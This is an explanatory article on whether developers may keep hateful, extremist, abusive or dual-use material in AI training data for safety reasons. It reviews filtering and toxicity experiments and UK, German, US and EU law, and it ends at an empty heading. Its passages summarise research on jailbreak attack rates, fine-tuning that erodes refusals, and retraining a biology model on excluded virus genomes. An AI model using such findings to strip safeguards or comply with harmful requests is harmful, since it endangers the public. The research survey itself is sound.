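# Legal and Ethical Limits on Training AI with Harmful Content for Safety

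## What it means to train on harmful content for safety

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text and images, mostly copied from the public web. Some of that material is hateful, some explains how to do dangerous things, and a small part is illegal to possess. Developers usually try to remove such material. Some researchers argue that developers should sometimes keep it, because a model that has learned from harmful material can recognise it and becomes easier to steer away from it. Safety-motivated inclusion means knowingly keeping harmful material in training data, or adding it, because the developer expects it to make the model safer. Whether a developer may do this depends on what the material is, how the developer obtained it, and why the developer holds it.

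### How harmful material gets into training data

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. They first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to respond to a user. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and the model learns, among other things, to refuse some requests.

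Filtering means removing chosen material from a dataset before training a model on it. It is attractive because a model cannot easily repeat what it never learned, whereas teaching a model to refuse in post-training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and filtered models resist later harmful retraining better than models whose knowledge was deleted after training. Labelling is the hard part, because people or software must decide which of several billion pages are harmful.

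Many of those pages come from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. Its November 2026 archive alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Software gathers the pages with almost no human involvement and favours sites that many other sites link to. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it. Model builders therefore rely on filtered versions, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) lists C4, RefineWeb and FineWeb among them. The filters behind the popular versions were crude when the Mozilla Foundation looked at them. Many mainly targeted pornography and clutter such as menu text, and did not address other problems.

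*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the pages in large web datasets are harmful, meaning that they promote hatred, give instructions for self-harm or fraud, or do similar things. A further 3.4 to 10.6 percent discuss the same subjects without promoting them, as a news report or a clinic's advice page does. If the lower estimate for harmful pages held for the November 2026 crawl, that crawl would contain about 46 million of them. The paper calls harmful pages "toxic", but in most experiments the word refers more narrowly to insulting, hateful or threatening language, usually identified by an automatic score.

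Better filters help, but unevenly. Mendu and colleagues built one that caught 81 percent of all harmful pages in their test set, judged against labels that another AI model had assigned. For hate and violence it caught only 44 percent, and about four in ten of the pages it flagged there were false alarms. Most of the filter's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident. Filters can also remove mentions of the people they are meant to protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier work that found C4's filtering was associated with a loss of words for groups vulnerable to discrimination. So a developer who filters conscientiously still trains on some harmful text and loses some harmless text.

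### Three kinds of material

"Harmful content" is not a legal category. The useful distinction for a developer is whether the law restricts possessing the material, restricts only publishing it or using it in certain ways, or does not restrict it at all.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest example of material that is illegal to hold. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it is a crime to create, possess or distribute abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Because possession is itself an offence, not publishing the dataset is not a defence for a developer. The law also affects developers of text models, because it forbids possessing a document that gives advice on sexually abusing children.

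Other material, including most hate speech and extremist propaganda, is legal to hold, but the law limits its publication or use. For example, rules that the British regulator Ofcom finalised in November 2026 would require platforms to keep suspected hate and terrorist content out of children's recommendation feeds, but would not forbid keeping a copy. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The law varies by country, and some countries punish possession of particular extremist documents. Certain technical information is also legal to hold, but export controls can restrict who may receive it.

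The remaining material is lawful but offensive. Mendu and colleagues include a Reddit thread abusing conservatives among their examples of harmful pages. In most democracies nobody needs permission to store or train on such a thread, and the objections concern what a model would learn from it.

Whether material is legal to keep is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Dual-use knowledge is technical information with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm, and much of it is openly available. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models. Scientists publish and exchange many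 of these viral genomes freely, so a virus genome may be as lawful to keep as a page of insults, although only the genome could contribute to an epidemic.

### What "deliberately" can mean

A developer may have harmful material in its training data because it did not look for it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of training its model, describes removing duplicate text, sexual and similar "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. Hateful passages or dangerous instructions that such general filters miss stay in the dataset, though no one decided to keep them. Even without looking, anyone who trains on web data can predict that some of it is harmful, though they may be unable to identify a single harmful page.

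Finding harmful material and choosing to keep it is different from training on it unknowingly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) identified hazardous sentences in scientific text, put a special marker in front of each one, and continued pretraining with the sentences in place. The aim was a model that keeps the scientific knowledge but refuses to help misuse it. A developer using this method knows what hazardous material it holds and where, and could have deleted it.

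Developers can also add harmful material deliberately. Some experimenters mix measured amounts of toxic text into otherwise clean data to test the claim that the resulting model is easier to correct. Others have trained Evo 2 further on the virus genomes its developers had excluded and found that this improved some of its dual-use capabilities, which matters to anyone who relies on the filter. But the British factsheet describes offenders who train image models on large quantities of abuse imagery to produce more of it. A rule based only on the act would cover both researchers and offenders. Distinguishing them by purpose would require some way to verify that purpose.

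Finally, an organisation may keep a separate copy of harmful content that never enters a training set. British police hold millions of files in the Child Abuse Image Database. At the border, software can check a phone against that collection in about 15 seconds and alert the officer to a match without displaying the image. Such tools generally use hash matching, which finds known illegal images by comparing short digital fingerprints. An AI developer might likewise want to keep what its filter removed, to build the next filter or to show an auditor what it did. This is ordinary record-keeping for offensive text, but keeping a copy of CSAM is illegal unless an exception applies.

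Safety-motivated inclusion means either finding harmful material in the training data and choosing to keep it, or adding it on purpose. It does not cover failing to check the data, which serves no safety purpose, or keeping a copy separate from training. Possession is a broader issue because even a developer who intends to delete everything harmful usually has to download it first. This problem arose in practice when a researcher found suspected abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. Whether holding a copy briefly or unknowingly is a crime depends on what the law requires the holder to have known.

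### Five uses that are easy to confuse

The phrase "training on harmful content" most naturally refers to training a generative model, which produces text or images. The model learns to predict the harmful examples, so it may later produce something similar. This is true even when the developer attaches a warning to the examples, because the model still trains on the harmful text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes inserting a tag for potentially unsafe content into harmful examples, with a 5 percent chance at each position in the text. The model learns to predict the tag along with the surrounding text, and software can later steer the model's output away from continuations in which the tag is likely.

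A detector also learns from harmful examples, but it outputs only a label, so it cannot write a hateful page. The filter that Mendu and colleagues built learned from about 253,000 web pages, and it rates each new page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories of harm. Detectors matter for CSAM as well, because the new Ofcom rules would require large platforms to look for abuse material that nobody has fingerprinted, at least in publicly shared content. A classifier can find such material, which hash matching cannot, but it has to learn from examples of some kind, and somebody has to be allowed to hold them.

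Teaching a model to refuse may not require showing it the original harmful material. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for risk on a scale from 0 to 5. They turned the texts that scored 4 or 5 into training conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They also rewrote sensitive pages to add context. For example, a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. In both cases the researchers had to hold the original to write its replacement, which matters little for lawful text but rules out the method for material that is illegal to hold.

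Testing a finished model involves no training. Red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, can begin with innocent prompts. Mendu and colleagues collected 10,376 responses from leading language models to open-ended prompts and found harmful content in 26.7 percent of them. The legal difficulty for testers is the output, because an image model that fails a test for CSAM has produced an illegal image.

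Research on removing knowledge from a model is unusual because it can require training on the dangerous material first. One approach, unlearning, alters a model's weights after training to suppress what it knows about a subject. Another confines the knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an advantage over filtering is that one training run can yield two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites an experiment in which such a method still worked when the researchers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a situation in which filtering fails. This is a serious reason to train on dual-use biology, but it doesn't give anyone a right to hold abuse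 images.

British law shows why the uses need separate answers. In November 2025 the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, that companies were "legally blocked", or ran significant legal risk, if they tested whether an AI model could produce CSAM. He proposed a defence for authorised testers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to create one by regulation, and the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Under such a defence, an authorised company could ask its own image model for an abuse image, within whatever conditions the regulations set, and record whether the safeguards held. If the same company put abuse images into its training data, hoping the model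 would learn to recognise and refuse them, a defence for testing would not, on any ordinary reading, cover it, even though the motive is child safety in both cases.

Whether a safety purpose changes what a developer may hold and use depends on the material and the use. Developers need no permission to use most offensive text, so the purpose changes nothing there, and the argument is about whether including the text works and who bears the consequences if it does not. In some other cases, the purpose changes nothing because the law does not accept it as an excuse. In the remaining cases, a good reason might make the difference if it is combined with the right safeguards or an official authorisation. The developer then has to show that the expected benefit is real and that it could not get the same benefit without the material.

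## Does training on toxic text or unsafe images make a model safer?

Experiments on small language models suggest that training on toxic text can make a model safer, provided the developer corrects the model afterwards. Before that correction, these models are more toxic than models trained on cleaner text. Labelling harmful text, rewriting it or adding commentary has improved safety in more experiments, and in larger models, than leaving it unchanged. For images, the main controlled experiment found that a larger share of unsafe training images made a model easier to prompt into unsafe output.

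### What a toxicity filter costs

Interest in keeping toxic text in training data grew partly out of research on filtering it out. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some models, they first removed the more toxic documents from the C4 dataset. They identified these with the Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be insulting, threatening, profane or hostile to a group. The strictest filter kept only 61 percent of the text. Heavy filtering produced the least toxic models, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic language. Models were best at recognising it when the filter instead removed the least toxic documents. With the strictest filter, scores on general question answering fell by an average of 2.7 percent.

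Filtering may reduce capability partly because of the kind of document it removes. Documents with high toxicity scores were longer and of higher quality than average, perhaps because books contain swearing and sex scenes. Some of the loss may also come from having less text. To separate these effects in small models, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted the 3.39 percent of training sentences that were toxic or hateful. The models became much less biased and slightly less capable. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced capability just as much, without reducing bias as far. In those models, at least, the loss of capability came from the smaller dataset, so a developer could avoid much of it by replacing the removed text.

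Another option is to keep toxic text and label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most passages that scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, and a matching non-toxic label before most that scored below 0.1. At test time, they began each prompt with a non-toxic label and measured the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Labelling cut that probability by 61 percent compared with a model trained without labels. Filtering cut it by 17 percent, even though the researchers had replaced the deleted passages with harmless ones. Most of the gain from labelling appeared only when the prompt carried the label.

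### The 4chan experiment

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for leaving toxic text in the training data without labels. Its argument starts from how a language model represents concepts. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for a common, harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the harmless concept too.

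Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If concept *i* has the direction *v<sub>i</sub>*, with length 1, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other concept:

*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. To see how entanglement depends on training data, the researchers trained a tiny four-dimensional model on sequences from three artificial generators, which gave it 12 features to represent. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. The researchers then made one generator's sequences rare and gradually restored them. The rare features began more entangled than the others and approached the ordinary level of about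 0.8 as their data increased. More data therefore removed their disadvantage but did not make them less entangled than usual.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of C4 in every dataset and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 and trained two models at each step. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scores ranged from 31.2 percent with no toxic data to 32.8 percent when the toxic share was 20 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so even losing all ability on the exam would have lowered scores by only about 6 points.

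To check whether adding 4chan data helped a model represent toxicity, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They trained one on each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text, using 8,960 statements that people had rated as toxic or not. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean model. The more useful difference was that the model with 4chan data had more heads that separated toxic from harmless statements well.

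Activation steering uses those heads. As the model writes, software shifts the activations of selected heads along the direction that leads away from toxicity, without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They compared steering with a written instruction to be respectful and with two standard post-training methods: supervised finetuning, which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. The table gives their results for the clean model and the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data. ToxiGen consists of statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic completions. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is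 better in every column.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
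| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen, with almost no increase in loss. For steering, the benefit peaked at about 10 percent 4chan data. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The toxic data made little difference to supervised finetuning but a large difference to DPO. The DPO result may matter most in practice, because developers already use such methods and the loss barely changed.

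The lowest toxicity scores in the table are less impressive than they look, because text that is becoming incoherent can score low on toxicity and still be useless. The strongly steered 4chan model had a loss of 3.23, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens, up from about 14 before steering.

Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still clearly less toxic, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only gets down to 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage nearly disappears at higher steering strengths, where it scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88. One likely reason for the difference between benchmarks is that the added posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where attacks on demographic groups are common, and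 ToxiGen focuses on such attacks. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen.

Another test measured resistance to deliberate attack, using software that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of requests against the clean model and 82 percent against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent. That second gap is 15 requests out of 200 and could be chance. The 4chan posts differ from C4 in format and subject as well as toxicity, so a model trained on added posts from a polite forum would have shown how much of the effect came from the toxicity itself.

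No one appears to have published a direct replication by early December 2026, but newer work bears on the explanation. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code-writing models after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the models complied with most of the harmful ones. A model can therefore represent this distinction and still comply, so higher probe accuracy is weak evidence of safety.

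*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a possible drawback of early exposure. The researchers trained some models on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance before safety training, and gave others the safety training alone. Both groups then refused almost everything on a standard test. When both were trained on the same new harmful examples, the previously exposed models relapsed faster at all three sizes tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models that look equally safe may therefore not stay equally safe under later training. However, the earlier examples taught the models to obey harmful requests, which is different from pretraining on abusive posts.

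### Rewriting, tagging and commentary

Maini and colleagues tested whether a model needs to train on harmful text itself to become safer, or only needs some exposure to its subject matter. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data and gave each the usual safety training, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but are known to erode refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

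The model trained on the raw web data complied with harmful requests 38.8 percent of the time. Keeping only text with a risk score of 0 raised that rate to 43.8 percent. Adding rewritten versions of moderately risky pages lowered it to 33.6 percent. Adding the refusal conversations made from the worst pages lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

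The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is the best support here for Li and colleagues' view that a model can be too sheltered. But the filter behind it was strict enough to remove pages with even slight risk scores, and the researchers had tuned it to catch as much as possible even if that meant more false alarms. It therefore also removed a good deal of ordinary discussion of sensitive subjects from the sheltered model's training data. The rewritten pages then improved safety more than the originals had. This suggests that the model benefited from learning about harmful subjects and did not need the original wording.

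The lowest rate, about 8 percent, came from tagging unsafe passages during pretraining and then using a search to generate text. At each step, the search discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag next. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 percent. Unlike rewriting, tagging counts as safety-motivated inclusion.

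*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied when these measures began. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, with the rewritten text, refusals and tags introduced at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the base models that began the measures at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With the tag-based search, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Later starts also meant less safety data overall, although more of it did not consistently make a model safer. The study shares researchers and datasets with Maini and colleagues' work, so its result for safe-only training does not independently confirm theirs.

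*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens. About 5.5 percent of the tokens were in documents that a classifier rated as harmful. In one version these documents were left unchanged, and in another the model was not trained to predict them. The remaining versions kept the documents but added short first-person comments that judged the content against a written set of values. Similar comments were added to an equal amount of harmless text.

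Every version with comments resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, better than both the untouched and the filtered versions. Comments throughout pretraining also led to safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, while comments added only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. The untouched version contained the same harmful documents as the commented ones but showed none of these improvements, so the comments appear to explain them. The comments may still work better on harmful documents than they would on harmless text alone.

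Other results suggest that a developer can get some protection without a large store of raw toxic text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added 219 million tokens of safety text in the final part of pretraining. Compared with ordinary web text, this reduced the later erosion of refusals from 51.2 to 35.3 on one benchmark and from 11.8 to 7.9 on another. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic passages before training, which made the models much less toxic but slightly reduced the quality of their writing. But in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias much less than deleting them did, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

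Labelling toxic examples can also help during post-training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive Reddit replies, each paired with a prompt that asked for a mean or harassing answer. This is meant to teach the model to tie the behaviour to the request, so that it is less likely to harass people when nobody asks it to. Prompts unrelated to toxicity, such as "Answer in English", worked less well.

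### Unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on an image generator. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly on about 8 million captioned images, varying only the share that an automatic classifier had flagged as unsafe, for example as violent, sexual or hateful. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to provoke unsafe output.

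When the training data contained no flagged images, 16.6 percent of the output was unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, 25.5 percent when 5 percent were, and 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. Harmless prompts produced about 1 percent unsafe images regardless of the training data, so ordinary users would not notice the difference.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2 percent unsafe output in a dataset of 1 million and 20.6 percent in a dataset of 8 million. Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on image quality. Longpre and colleagues' text filters did reduce ability, but the strictest of them removed 39 percent of the data, while the image filter removed only 1.2 percent.

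Friedrich and colleagues tested possible explanations for the 16.6 percent that remained after filtering. In case the classifier had missed unsafe images, they kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, but the rate was still 13.6 percent. They also checked whether the result came from using unusual, AI-generated training images, but training on filtered photographs and other real images from the web raised the rate to 23.1 percent. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6 percent. They conclude that the generator can combine elements of individually safe images into an unsafe one.

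The risk that remains after filtering shows that filtering is not enough by itself, but it is not a reason to add unsafe images, which made the output worse at every level tested. The experiment does not refute Li and colleagues, whose claim concerns how a model responds to correction, because Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether steering or safety training works better on models trained on more unsafe images.

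The closest they came to safety training was to fine-tune every model on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures. This made every model less safe. Among those trained on 8 million images, the cleanest one worsened the most, rising from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, but it was still the safest. The fine-tuning was meant to produce better-looking pictures, though, so it is weak evidence of how the models would respond to safety training.

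Unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and showed no significant relationship with hate or self-harm. The safety case for including unsafe images is therefore weakest for sexual ones. The experiment contained no illegal material, and Friedrich and colleagues note that they could not legally have used any.

### Would this work in a large deployed model?

Li and colleagues trained their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, the 10 percent share of toxic text that gave the best result would be a trillion tokens. Developers would have to add toxic text on purpose to reach that share, because unfiltered web text contains far less. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of the passages in their mostly web-based collection had a toxicity score above 0.5. Li and colleagues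 advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

It is also unclear whether a large model would need extra toxic data. If the benefit depends on the number of toxic examples, a 10-trillion-token dataset that is still 0.1 percent toxic after filtering contains 10 billion toxic tokens, about five times as many as Li and colleagues' 10 percent dataset. If it depends on their share of the data, filtering could still leave the concept of toxicity poorly represented. Larger models also have more dimensions, which should leave concepts less crowded. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that models with enough capacity to represent noisy data do better without cleaning. That argument is about how well a model learns in general, so it does not settle how filtering affects safety.

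Steering can reduce toxicity without special pretraining data. *CausalDetox* (2026) adjusted and steered 18 attention heads in Llama 3 8B, an existing model eight times the size of Olmo-1B. The model's toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 0.25 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little effect on its ability to predict text. To justify adding toxic data, a developer would have to show that it improves on what such methods achieve with a normally trained model.

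Much of the evidence on text also depends on the Perspective API, which Longpre and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used to score output. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it flags some neutral text and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) warns that automatic toxicity classifiers are biased against text that mentions identity groups, so a model could improve its score by avoiding any mention of minorities. Prabhumoye and colleagues used the API both to label their training text and to grade the results, which could make their method look more effective than it is. Toxicity scores also mostly reflect hostile language, so a polite explanation of how to defraud a pensioner would be rated as harmless.

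The results for toxic text also do not necessarily apply to other harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that models trained on toxicity-filtered data were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, whereas filtering out dangerous biological knowledge gave lasting protection. A plausible reason is that a model must recognise abuse to refuse to produce it, but cannot reveal a dangerous procedure it never learned.

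Whether raw toxic text is worth including also depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every answer. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the 4chan model without steering, and that model scores 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the clean one. *A Coin Flip Per Token* points out that the features used to reduce toxicity could also be used to increase it. A cleaner internal representation of toxicity would presumably make both easier. Unlike steering, DPO changes the weights, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model previously trained on harmful data may lose its safety training sooner when someone fine-tunes it again. For a model with published weights, the current evidence favours filtering or rewriting toxic text over leaving it in raw.

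## The law on keeping hateful and extremist material

Most countries that restrict hateful or extremist material punish people for spreading it, or for holding it in order to spread it. Keeping it privately is usually lawful. Training makes more copies, but nobody outside the lab sees them, so under these laws it counts as holding the material. Releasing the same text as a dataset counts as publishing it. It is less clear whether releasing a trained model does, because legislators wrote these laws with texts, recordings and symbols in mind, and no court appears to have decided how they apply to model weights.

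A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A lab archives a hateful forum, pretrains a model on the archive, publishes the archive as a dataset, and later publishes the model's weights. The forum contains racist abuse, Holocaust denial, swastikas, posts praising mass shootings, and rumours about named people. In a similar real case, Papasavva and colleagues published more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in 2020, and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on them and released the weights in 2022.

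### Keeping the archive and training on it

The United States is the most permissive of the main jurisdictions. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing speech merely because it is hateful. There is also no general offence of possessing hateful or extremist text. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man even for keeping obscene films at home.

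German law restricts far more speech, but on an ordinary reading it also does not prohibit an archive that never leaves the lab. Section 130 of the *German Criminal Code* (1998) covers Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred against ethnic, religious and similar groups. Section 86a covers the symbols of banned organisations, such as the swastika. Both sections apply to people who produce or stock the material only if they intend to disseminate it or use it publicly, or to help someone else do so.

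Section 23 of the UK's *Public Order Act 1986* makes it an offence to possess threatening, abusive or insulting written material "with a view to" its display, publication or distribution, if the holder intends to stir up racial hatred or racial hatred is a likely result. A court judges that likelihood by the publication the holder has in view, or can reasonably be inferred to have in view. The maximum sentence is seven years. The test is stricter for hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, where the material must be threatening and the holder must intend to stir up hatred.

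A lab's plans can therefore make its archive illegal before it publishes anything. While the lab keeps the forum archive only for internal training, it commits no offence under section 23. If it then decides to release the archive, and the release would be likely to stir up racial hatred, possessing the existing copy becomes a crime. A lab that intends to rely on internal use should record at the outset what the archive is for and who may access it.

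Section 23 has a defence for people who did not know what the material contained and had no reason to suspect it, but it has no defence for research. The existing defence might protect a developer who unknowingly downloaded racist pages in a general web crawl, but it would not protect a lab that chose the forum because it was hateful.

A few countries punish possession alone. New Zealand's censor banned the manifesto of the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, which made it a crime to hold a copy without an exemption. The gunman had announced the attack on 8chan, a forum similar to 4chan, so an archive of such a forum could easily include the manifesto. Since 2024 Australia has also criminalised holding violent extremist material obtained online, although it allows a defence for some research. Britain criminalises possessing information useful to terrorists, an offence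 that mainly concerns manuals and other technical material. A lab with staff or servers in several countries therefore needs to check whether each country bans specific documents, as well as its general rule on possession.

### Publishing the dataset

In the United States, the lab could lawfully publish most of the archive. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A compressed file of old forum posts is very unlikely to meet that test. Free speech protections do not cover threats, but a lab that republishes other people's threats for study is not threatening anyone. Federal law also forbids material support for foreign terrorist organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld that ban for work coordinated with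 such a group, but distinguished such work from independent advocacy. The lab would be at risk if it released propaganda at a group's request, but it is not doing that here.

In Germany the lab would need an exception, because sections 86a and 130 are meant to prevent this kind of publication. The Code exempts acts that serve civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. The exemption covers disseminating hateful content or banned symbols and denying the Holocaust, but not the basic offence of inciting hatred in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace.

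The publication itself has to serve the exempt purpose. A lab has a good argument if it gives the archive to other researchers to test safety methods, but a weaker one if it lets anyone download the archive and merely mentions safety in the description. No German court appears to have decided whether releasing training data for a commercial model counts as research.

Labeling every post in a dataset as hateful might help a lab defend keeping posts that contain Nazi symbols. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice acquitted a mail-order dealer who sold goods showing crossed-out swastikas, because the goods were obviously opposed to Nazism. A lab could argue that its labels make its own opposition equally obvious. But anyone can delete the labels from a text file, and the posts would then read as they did on the forum.

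Uploading the archive to a foreign server does not necessarily avoid German law. The *German Criminal Code* also applies to some hateful content that people upload from abroad, if it is accessible in Germany and suited to disturbing the public peace there. This rule covers German nationals and people whose livelihood is based in Germany.

British law has no equivalent research exception. In England and Wales, section 19 of the Public Order Act makes it an offence to publish or distribute racially inflammatory material to the public or a section of it, subject to the same test of intention or likelihood, so the probable audience matters a great deal. A huge file of unsorted posts in a repository for machine-learning researchers is less likely to stir up racial hatred than a website displaying the most extreme ones. The courts could still reach a file hosted overseas. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle*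 (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions over racist articles on a website hosted in California, because the defendants had done much of the work in England.

Prosecutors in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent to bring such a case, and a prosecution of a genuine research lab seems unlikely. But that is a prediction about how officials would use their discretion, and it does not give the lab a right to publish.

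The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within one hour. For a lab's dataset, the hosting service would be the repository that holds it, and the lab would be the repository's user. Terrorist content includes material that incites terrorist offences, for example by glorifying them, and thereby creates a danger that someone will commit one. Ordinary racist abuse does not qualify, although posts celebrating a mass shooting might.

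The regulation exempts material that people disseminate for research or to counter terrorism, but the authorities must assess the "true purpose" of the dissemination. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, explains that the rules apply only to content available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The regulation's preamble adds that material behind a registration page still counts as public if the site admits everyone automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. The lab may therefore be able to keep the dataset outside this regulation by approving each user manually, though that would not by itself settle whether the dataset is legal under German or British criminal law.

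### Publishing the weights

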